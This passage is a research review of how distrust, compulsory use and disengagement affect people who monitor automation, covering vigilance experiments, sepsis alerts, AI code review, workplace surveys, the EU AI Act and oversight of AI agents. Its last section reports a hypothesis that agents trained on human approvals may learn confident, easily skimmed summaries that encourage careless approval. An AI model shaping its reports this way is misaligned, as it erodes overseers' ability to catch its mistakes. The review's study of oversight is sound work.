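*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) came closest to testing whether distrust leads to disengagement. Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated drone's autopilot in two 50-minute sessions on different days. In each session the autopilot steered round 67 groups of obstacles. It chose the wrong side 27 times in one session (40%) and 5 times in the other (7%).

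The volunteers could not steer the drone themselves. They had to click a button to acknowledge every avoidance maneuver and every return to course, and another button to make the drone descend if it was about to hit something. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been, how much they trusted the autopilot and how much mental effort they needed.

Frequent errors lowered trust from 3.82 to 2.93 on a five-point scale and slightly increased mental effort. They had no detectable effect on how often people thought about unrelated things (p = 0.52), and trust ratings did not predict it either (p = 0.90). Unrelated thoughts did increase over time, from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

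Minds did not wander measurably more with either autopilot. The researchers had expected more wandering with the reliable one, because people would become complacent, while the pessimistic account predicts more with the unreliable one. With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Distrust could also have made some people more watchful and others less interested, and these effects could have canceled out. But any effect of distrust was probably small compared with the effect of time.

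The volunteers still caught most of the errors, about 23 of the 27 in the unreliable session and 4.6 of the 5 in the reliable one (the paper lists these figures under the wrong sessions). Errors were easy to notice because an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, and the volunteers could then prevent the collision with one click. Mind wandering would probably do more harm when operators have to look for errors themselves.

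Having little to do may affect operators' engagement more than their trust in the automation does. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator. At higher levels of automation, when they were not interacting with the system, the pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

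Gouraud and colleagues also suggest that people disengage because automation weakens their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. They may then stop caring about the goal and turn to thoughts they find more useful. This idea resembles Szalma's argument about autonomy and could explain why people withdraw when they are made to use automation. The drone experiment did not test this idea, since the volunteers had the same control over the autopilot in both sessions.

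### Disengagement and drowsiness in eye movements

Operators can respond slowly because they have withdrawn effort or because they are getting sleepy, and an employer could easily mistake one for the other. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for signs in people's eyes that would distinguish the two. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a large change in altitude, speed, heading or flap position, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. They waited between 8 and 92 seconds for each change.

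The researchers assumed that people disengage during long waits and become less alert over the whole session. After longer waits, people responded more slowly, and in the seconds before a change they moved their eyes less often and looked at each spot for slightly longer. The estimates imply about 10% fewer eye movements after the longest wait than after the shortest. Time on the task had a different effect. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but the evidence for this was weaker.

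If these patterns hold up, an eye tracker might show whether an operator needs something to do or needs sleep, but it can't yet do so reliably. A computer using eye measurements alone correctly predicted whether a person was about to respond quickly or slowly at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment also had no independent measure of disengagement, and people may respond slowly after a long wait because they are less ready to press a key, even if they are still trying.

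Accuracy did not fall with longer waits or over the session, but the researchers excluded the trials on which people gave no response, about 10% of the total. On some of those trials, people probably failed to notice a change, which is the error that matters most in real monitoring. The experiment therefore shows that people respond more slowly after a long wait, but it cannot show whether they miss more changes.

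### From low engagement to missed signals

*Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) gives better evidence on missed signals. In its first experiment, 220 students completed two 12-minute vigilance tasks. Their task engagement fell by about 1.1 standard deviations and their distress rose by about 0.6, while their hit rates declined. More engaged students detected more signals on the task that required comparing two lines on the screen. Engagement did not directly affect detection on the harder task, which also required memory.

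In the second experiment, all 204 participants did the tasks on two days, and 96 of them had a cold on the second day. Colds lowered both engagement and detection, and in the statistical model the loss of engagement could account for the whole effect on detection. Poor performance cannot cause a cold, so this is better evidence than a simple correlation. But colds affect people in many ways, and this kind of model cannot rule out an unmeasured cause.

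A low engagement score on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean that someone has decided to stop trying. The score depends partly on energy, so an exhausted nurse who is trying hard could score as low as one who has given up. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues make a similar distinction in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* and note that vigilance researchers had not measured willingness to engage. Lower engagement probably makes people miss signals, but it is much less clear how often they choose to disengage.

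### Whether observers really lose sensitivity

Researchers also disagree about what declines when detection falls. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many reported losses of sensitivity are changes in the criterion. Observers in most vigilance tasks raise very few false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can hardly fall further when they become more cautious. Only the hit rate drops noticeably, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

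Thomson and colleagues ran an online task in which people looked for names of four-legged animals. They added names of other animals to make false alarms more common. Counting only false alarms to these similar names, the researchers found that people became more cautious over time but no less sensitive.

Fraulini and colleagues accept that observers become more cautious, but defend the traditional view that sensitivity falls too. They cite a review of 42 studies that found substantial losses of sensitivity, and they point out that rare false alarms distort estimates of the criterion as well. They also doubt that much can be learned about traditional vigilance tasks from a 12-minute word task done at home.

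Lapses in attention complicate both positions. An operator with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a sensitivity (d') of 2.93 and a criterion (c) of 0.18. If, later in the shift, the operator stops looking for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those lapses, but otherwise judges as before, the hit rate falls to 0.72 and the false-alarm rate to 0.04. The standard formulas then give a d' of 2.33 and a c of 0.58. The operator seems to have become less sensitive and more cautious, although neither is true while the operator is looking.

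Researchers can separate these causes by using signals of different strengths. Observers who have become more cautious mainly miss weak signals, while those who have stopped looking also miss obvious ones. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that the first study to use this method found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses. Later studies consistently found only the increases in caution and lapses.

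*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* applied similar reasoning to a task with numbers. The 180 participants spent 12 minutes imagining they were monitoring a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings and had to decide whether the four together indicated an attack. Readings averaged 490 normally and 510 during an attack, with a lot of overlap. Attacks made up 20% of the trials.

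The researchers fitted a model in which people either judged the readings or lapsed and guessed. Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess that there was an attack. Their criterion did not change, and their judgments while attentive became slightly more accurate. These changes largely canceled out, so the hit rate barely changed.

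People had an unusually good chance of staying vigilant in this experiment because it was short, attacks were common, and the cut-off of 500 was easy to remember. In another task with numbers, at most 2% of events were signals, and hit rates dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Signals can be even rarer for a nurse or a train controller. Still, the modeling shows that a person can lapse more often while the overall results look stable.

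Given these studies, caution and lapses are more likely explanations of many declines than a steady loss of sensitivity. Disengagement could therefore explain many of them, since an operator who has given up may look less often, report less, or both. For the same reason, a fall in d' alone is weak evidence that an operator has run out of attention.

### When checking seems needless and when it seems futile

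Operators who have given up on a system can behave like those who trust it too much. Both check little and miss errors, but complacent operators think checking is unnecessary, while disengaged operators may think it is futile.

The rule for when a check is worth making can express this difference. It compares *p* × *L*, the chance of an error times the loss it would cause, with *C*, the cost of the check, and it assumes that the operator can correct every error they find. If *r* is the chance that finding an error leads to a correction, a check is worthwhile only when

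*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Complacent operators stop checking because they think *p* is low. Operators who find checking futile may think *p* is high but *r* is close to zero. In the earlier figures, an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes and a check takes 25 seconds. If the aid is wrong 40% of the time, checking saves time only if *r* is above 25 ÷ (0.4 × 600), or about 10%. An operator who expects to be overruled more than about 90% of the time therefore has no practical reason to check, even though the aid is often wrong.

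Compulsion can lower *r* by taking away an operator's power to act on what they notice. The Washington train controller who worried about train T-111's speed did not think he could overrule the system. He was still watching the train, so feeling powerless does not always make people stop looking. But the same controller could plausibly pay less attention after a year of warnings that had no effect.

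Complacency and disengagement need different remedies. Evidence of a system's failures can help complacent operators by correcting their estimate of *p*, but it would only confirm what disengaged operators already believe. Disengaged operators need a realistic chance of correcting the errors they find.

No study has directly shown operators disengaging because checking seemed futile. In Gouraud and colleagues' drone experiment, volunteers could prevent every collision with one click, so they had good reason to keep watching even when they trusted the autopilot less. A direct test would give everyone the same unreliable system but let only half of them correct it. If both groups distrusted the system equally and those who couldn't correct it checked less, the likely cause would be that checking seemed futile to them. Researchers would have to record where people looked as well as what they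 reported, since people who expect to be ignored may notice an error and say nothing.

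## Evidence from workplaces where use is compulsory

Nurses, software engineers and insurance staff often have to use or respond to automated systems they doubt. Studies of their work show parts of the pessimistic account, in which losing choice leads to distress and distress leads to missed signals. None measured compulsion, distrust, stress and missed signals in the same people. The studies of nurses give the clearest evidence of compulsion, and those of software engineers give the best evidence on attention.

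### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Nurses have good reason to doubt sepsis alerts, because few patients develop sepsis and most alerts are false. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of a widely used model from Epic, a health records company. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases in advance and produced six false alerts for every true one.

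Those figures count each hospital stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. That ratio is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. The hospitals ran the model without showing its alerts to staff, so the study measured the model's reliability but not whether staff distrusted it.

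Nurses and hospitals can disagree about whether responding to an alert is compulsory. Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse who doubted an alert about a patient with leukemia, drew the patient's blood despite the risk of infection, and the test for sepsis was negative. She said that nurses could face discipline if they overrode the system and were wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital replied that its protocols are recommended but not required, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care. But a nurse who expects to be punished has little practical choice, whatever the policy is.

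Union surveys suggest that other nurses feel similarly constrained. In one survey of 1,042 nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in their patients' interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed over 2,300 members in early 2024. Among those whose facilities use software to score a patient's risks or likely outcome, 40% said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgment. The union campaigns against these systems, so its surveys are better evidence that compulsion happens than of how common it is.

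Distrust does not seem to have made Beebe inattentive. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman whose sepsis alert led the charge nurse to order intravenous fluids. Hart noticed that the woman had a dialysis catheter, so her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and prescribed a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart's attention may have prevented serious harm. Both cases fit the rival account, in which distrust keeps operators alert. However, nurses who had stopped looking closely would probably not have such stories to tell journalists.

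An alert that staff must answer can still help patients. In the SCREEN trial, researchers switched on a sepsis alert in 45 hospital wards, five at a time and in random order. A nurse and a physician had to acknowledge each alert, according to *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reported that, among the trial's 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. Possible harms included overuse of antibiotics, according to *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*.

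SCREEN shows that a hospital can have a good reason to impose a system that some nurses would rather switch off. But it compared an alert with no alert, so it does not show whether making staff acknowledge the alert was useful. Many staff may not want to switch such a system off. In a survey described in *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, 77% of respondents had a positive or neutral view of how useful their hospital's sepsis alert was.

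### Alert fatigue and moral distress

In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large Romanian hospital about their alert fatigue, their moral distress and how likely they would be to override AI alerts in imagined situations. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it. In one question, they asked whether nurses felt pressured to follow a system's recommendation against their own judgment, which is close to asking about compelled use of a distrusted system.

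Nurses with more alert fatigue were more inclined to override alerts. On a scale from 8 to 40, intention to override averaged 18.9 in the high-fatigue group and 9.4 in the low-fatigue group. Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the association. That part was smaller among nurses who felt safe to speak up in their teams.

Some of this association may come from overlap between the questions. Nurses reported on the fatigue questionnaire whether they dismissed alerts without fully reading them, and on the override questionnaire whether they would dismiss an alert. Nurses who often dismiss alerts would score high on both, even if fatigue had no effect on them. Each nurse also answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether distress makes nurses want to override alerts or whether nurses who already disagree with the alerts become distressed.

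Overriding an alert is also different from disengaging. Hart refused to follow one because he had looked carefully at the patient, while another nurse might dismiss the same alert without looking. Clej and colleagues measured only what nurses intended to do. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on the hospital's AI tools, so many may have been expressing a general attitude to AI.

### Engineers who review AI-written code

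Software companies differ in how hard they push AI. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed 56 experienced developers, of whom 30% said their employer encouraged the use of AI tools and 52% said their employer allowed it with restrictions. But an engineer who never uses AI may still have to review code that colleagues wrote with it, reading each proposed change and deciding whether to approve it or send it back. Refusing these reviews could mean refusing much of the job.

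In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company that encouraged them to experiment with AI, and interviewed 24 others. One interviewee used to review code less rigorously when its author had a good record, but now thought every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's, because the author might have barely read it. Distrust made this reviewer want to check more, as the rival account predicts.

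Reviewers did not always have the time or energy for those checks. The researchers asked 322 developers to compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding. More of them felt worse than felt no worse:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for it | 53% | 19% |

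In a similar comparison, 47% said they now more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, and 19% said they failed less often. One interviewee, who had been asked to stay in full control of the code, described suddenly losing the patience to read it line by line.

This looks like the last part of the pessimistic chain, in which strain leads people to check less. But developers also reported larger changes to review and more pressure to work quickly, and either could reduce checking even without distrust. They were describing their own work from memory, and only 9% of those invited gave usable answers.

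Developers at the same company could also use AI to explain unfamiliar code or look for mistakes when reviewing. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made their reviews worse. Developers may therefore like using AI to review code and still find it draining to review code that other people's AI has written.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied what reviewers did rather than what they remembered. They analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth.

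Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have approved more code but inspected it just as thoroughly.

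That argument uses the number of comments to measure how carefully reviewers inspected the code. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to improve, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. The AI agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of how many faults the agents' code contained, so it is unclear whether reviewers missed more faults or had fewer to find.

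If the reviewers did become careless, growing trust is a more plausible explanation than growing distrust, since they approved more of the agents' work. Polished code may encourage such trust. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' views, quotes a warning that senior engineers were approving code that looked well written but contained subtle bugs. The same team could develop both this complacency and exhaustion from checking.

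### Insurance claims adjusters

There is much less evidence on caseworkers. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis by Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. Insurance claims adjusters were the most hostile to AI, with 98% negativity, and people in leadership roles were the most positive.

Merchant argues that workers' feelings about AI depend on how much power they have. Managers can choose when to use it and rarely suffer for its mistakes, while many office workers have to use it and answer for the results. The office workers' position resembles the high-strain job in Karasek's model. But managers may also be more positive because they are less afraid of losing their jobs.

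Glassdoor's figures measure the tone of reviews that people chose to write. They are good evidence of resentment among adjusters but almost no evidence about vigilance, because they cannot show whether adjusters were allowed to override an automated decision, or whether those who hated the software missed more errors in claims.

### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Surveys across many occupations link AI at work to stress. In *AI and Stress*, Dang and Huynh (2026) matched Finnish workers who used AI with similar workers who did not. Those who used AI were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress, from a baseline of about 17%. The difference was concentrated in certain groups, including workers who did not supervise anyone. This fits the idea that control protects people from stress, although matching can only account for differences that the survey recorded.

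Supervising AI seems to be more tiring than handing work over to it. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes a study of 1,488 US workers by the consulting firm and its academic partners. Of the AI users, 14% had experienced "brain fry", the study's term for mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. Workers who oversaw AI a lot reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did so less, according to Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools*. daily.dev's *'AI brain fry' affects employees managing too many agents* reports that using AI to take over repetitive tasks was associated with 15% less burnout.

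Workers with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring missed signals, but tired people may remember more of their errors, and making serious errors is itself exhausting. The workers most at risk were early adopters and people excited about the technology, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Overseeing AI can evidently exhaust even people who use it willingly and don't distrust it.

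A larger survey by Workplace Intelligence and the software vendor UKG found more discontent. It covered about 7,400 frontline employees and 1,770 executives in ten countries. Blake (2026) reports in *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* that 65% of the employees said AI had made their job harder, while 91% of executives thought it was making frontline jobs easier. Among employees who used AI, 49% said it had added to their workload and contributed to their burnout. Fifty-nine percent of employees said their employer had never asked how AI was affecting them.

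UKG's reported results do not compare compulsory with voluntary use, and the survey did not test vigilance. Burnout was also widespread among frontline employees generally, at 79%, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The survey shows that executives and employees disagree about AI, but an employee's job could become harder because the AI is unreliable, it brings in more customers, or the employer cut staff when introducing it.

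### Distrust, fear for one's job and extra work

Workers may give the same hostile answer in a survey because they think a tool is unreliable, because they fear it will replace them, or because it gives them more to do. A more accurate tool should reduce distrust, but it could make people more afraid of losing their jobs. It would reduce the extra work only if employers let staff check its output less and did not give them other tasks.

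In Glassdoor's analysis of workers' reviews, 20% of the criticisms of AI concerned being replaced, 14% concerned being made to use AI tools, and 9% concerned the company adopting AI too slowly. A negative comment about AI therefore may not come from someone who dislikes it. None of the main categories was clearly about inaccurate tools. The pessimistic account depends on compulsion and distrust occurring together, but only a fraction of the complaints clearly involved either one.

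Work can also intensify without compulsion. Tom's Hardware's *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows* describes an eight-month study at a US technology company with about 200 employees, where the pressure came from the employees themselves. AI let them take on tasks that they would otherwise have avoided or outsourced. Removing a mandate would do little for people who put this pressure on themselves.

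In a survey of 1,000 workers in Singapore, those whose organizations discouraged AI scored over 11 points lower on mental health than those whose organizations promoted it, according to The Straits Times' *Why AI's gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026). The article suggests that employers who discourage AI may be worse to work for in other ways, which could explain the gap. Similarly, employers who mandate AI may also monitor staff closely or be cutting jobs, so their workers' stress may not come from the mandate alone.

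### When staff cannot openly refuse

Operators who are not allowed to refuse a system can often avoid it less visibly, for example by turning off an alarm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. Staff sometimes ignored alarms, and in some cases people deliberately disabled them because the alarms had exhausted nurses in the past. A manager who sees few alarms may then conclude that the system has improved or that the patients are stable.

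Many hospitals let clinicians mute an alert for a while after it sounds, but even an approved workaround like this can make a system ineffective. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, its ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones fell almost to chance. This is probably because patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms earlier in their stay, and muting the system after those can block a later, correct alert.

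Token compliance means doing what a rule requires without the attention the rule was meant to produce. At a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, a sepsis alert kept returning until the nurse properly completed a screening form. The system raised more than twice as many alerts as it should have, often after staff had already recognized the illness. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* warns that nurses may start to close or skip the alerts inappropriately. If they complete the form just to stop the alert, the hospital's records will show that the patient was screened, and managers will see good compliance and miss the distrust.

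Office workers can comply in a similar way by making their use of AI visible. Some firms reward employees for the number of tokens they use, the small units of text that AI models process (beSpacific, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, 2026). *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which people increase their visible use of AI to look productive or loyal to the company's plans. An engineer who distrusts a tool could run it all day and discard the results, but still appear to be one of its most enthusiastic users.

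Some employees go further and undermine the system. A vendor's survey cited by State of AI, a website that collects research on AI adoption, found that 31% had sabotaged their company's AI strategy. The survey counted refusing to use a tool or its output as sabotage, so the figure may include people who refused openly and for good reasons. By that definition, Hart's refusal to give fluids could count. Hidden sabotage is more misleading, because managers may blame the tool for failures that staff caused, or blame the staff's skills when staff actually object to the tool.

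Sabotage is not always a sign of distrust either, because people who fear that AI will take their jobs may sabotage it because they expect it to work. Jamie MacLennan, an executive at the health services company Telus Health, said a significant number of staff were sabotaging AI plans but gave no figure. MacLennan blamed employers for telling people that AI would take their jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026).

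Managers can learn about distrust when staff can complain openly. EHRIntelligence reported that the University of Michigan paused Epic's earlier sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many and that they were causing fatigue. If the nurses had clicked through the alerts without complaining, the hospital might have taken their clicks as a reason to keep the system running.

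## What this means for human oversight of autonomous systems

The University of Michigan nurses who complained about sepsis alerts did what human overseers are supposed to do, which is notice a system's problems and get them corrected. Lawmakers and companies now rely on human oversight for systems that do much more than raise alerts. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. If people who distrust an agent stop watching it properly, they may miss the very mistakes they expected it to make.

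### What an overseer adds

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what it does, and treats reducing risk as its main purpose. Supporters hope that people will be better than AI at weighing ethical considerations and judging unusual cases. Critics reply that there is little evidence that people and AI reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. They also point out that companies often build these systems because human experts make mistakes, then expect the same experts to catch the system's mistakes.

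Overseers help only if they can tell a system's good actions from its bad ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers can miss signs of a problem because of poor attention, motivation or training.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions:

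- *Causal power* means that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access* means that they know enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control* means that they can decide on any available course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- *Fitting intentions* means that they want to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

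Each condition is a matter of degree, and some jobs need it met more fully than others. Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions by reasoning across psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and did not test whether people who meet them catch more errors.

Compelled use threatens causal power most directly, but people who can't switch a system off may still be able to correct it. For software that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. They do not count "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button, which only seem to make a difference. A nurse who is allowed to record that she disagrees with an alert but must follow the protocol anyway has a pseudo-option.

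An overseer may distrust an agent because it often fails, but that does not show which of its actions are wrong. Suspicious people may look harder for evidence, but they can look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they detected far more defects on some than on others. Since they were already making an effort, more of the same kind of checking might not have helped.

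More information from the agent may not help either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a detailed record of an agent's steps leads overseers to reject more correct work, because it gives them more claims to verify. The overseers in that study were AI models, so people may respond differently.

An overseer's self-control can fail because of the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Distrust may not prevent this, since it made no measurable difference to mind wandering in Gouraud and colleagues' drone experiment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's work an overlooked but critical part of oversight.

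An overseer can distrust a system and still have fitting intentions. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, distrusted the recommendation because he wanted to protect the patient. But a badly designed job can change what people want. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers may stop trying to understand the system, or override its output just to feel needed. Overseers can also have conflicting roles. An engineer who must approve an agent's code to meet a deadline has a reason not to look too closely, even if they distrust the agent.

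### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

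- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it "in any particular situation", or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private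 hospital could therefore keep an older alert system for years without having to meet the rules.

Over-reliance is the only human bias that Article 14 names. Sterz and colleagues find it odd to single out one bias when exhaustion and motivation also matter. People can also trust a system too little and override accurate output. But the requirements for an override and a way to halt the system apply whether or not the overseer trusts it. The Act therefore seems to rule out the most extreme form of compelled use, in which a high-risk system has no override, unless a provider could show that an override was inappropriate or disproportionate.

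The Act is less clear about employers who forbid the overseer to press a working stop button. Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design and supply their systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organizations that use the systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A ban on overriding the system would be hard to reconcile with that authority. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources, so a hospital might make a physician the official overseer and still require nurses to follow the alerts. The nurses would do much of the monitoring but might not have the powers that the Act gives overseers.

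Even official overseers have no clear right to stop using a system they distrust. An overseer can be allowed to reject the system's output in one situation and still have to use the system in the next. The duty to suspend a system that may present a risk falls on the deployer. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but Article 26 does not require the workers' agreement.

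Neither article directly addresses overseers who have formal authority but expect to be punished for using it. Sterz and colleagues note that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, because it regulates what people do rather than why. An overseer who has given up could therefore be ineffective despite having all the required powers and training.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

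Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that operators lose skill and awareness as automation does more of their work, and so are least prepared when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, and overseers who keep receiving approval requests start to approve them without much thought. Overseers also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at recognizing mistakes. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval even more likely.

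This position paper has no new data, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. As evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. In both studies, people used AI to help with a task rather than supervising an agent. Reduced connectivity during an easier task also does not necessarily mean people have lost an ability.

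The paper's evidence on careless review is more relevant. It cites research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that overseers take shortcuts, but not that they take more of them the longer they do the job. The evidence that staying attentive is difficult comes partly from personal accounts in a blog, a doctor's newsletter and an anonymous Reddit post. The paper presents the training problem as a possibility and does not describe a system in which it has happened.

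Some people may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agents more often. These users may have learned where to direct their attention, although the number of interruptions does not show whether they interrupted the right actions.

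Mitchell and colleagues mainly worry about people who accept too much, a problem closer to complacency than to the disengagement of someone who thinks checking is futile. Distrustful overseers might keep more of their skills if they work out the answers themselves. But if they have to approve an agent's work to get anything done, they may approve as much as people who trust it. Developers who trained an agent on those approvals would mistake reluctant compliance for satisfaction.

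### A thousand actions a day

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. An overseer reviews every action and either allows or stops it. The table compares an attentive overseer, a withdrawn one and a suspicious one.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
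| Attentive | 0.90 | 0.05 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Withdrawn | 0.70 | 0.02 | 7 | about 20 | 26% |
| Suspicious | 0.97 | 0.20 | 9.7 on average | 198 | 5% |

The suspicious overseer catches the most harmful actions, but about 19 out of 20 of the actions they stop are harmless. A manager who looked only at the percentage of correct decisions would prefer the withdrawn overseer, who is right 97.7% of the time, to the attentive one (95%) or the suspicious one (80%). Approving every action would be correct 99% of the time but would prevent no harm.

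Counting only the harm that overseers catch would also be misleading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test of how well people check AI output rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they catch, and recommends scoring false alarms as well.

The best level of suspicion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The attentive overseer catches two more harmful actions than the withdrawn one and wrongly stops about 30 more harmless ones, or 15 for each extra catch. The suspicious overseer catches only 0.7 more harmful actions than the attentive one and wrongly stops about 149 more harmless ones, or 212 for each extra catch. If a wrongful stop wastes five minutes, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a harmful action would take more than about 18 hours to put right. A deleted customer database could easily take that long, but a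 badly worded internal email probably would not.

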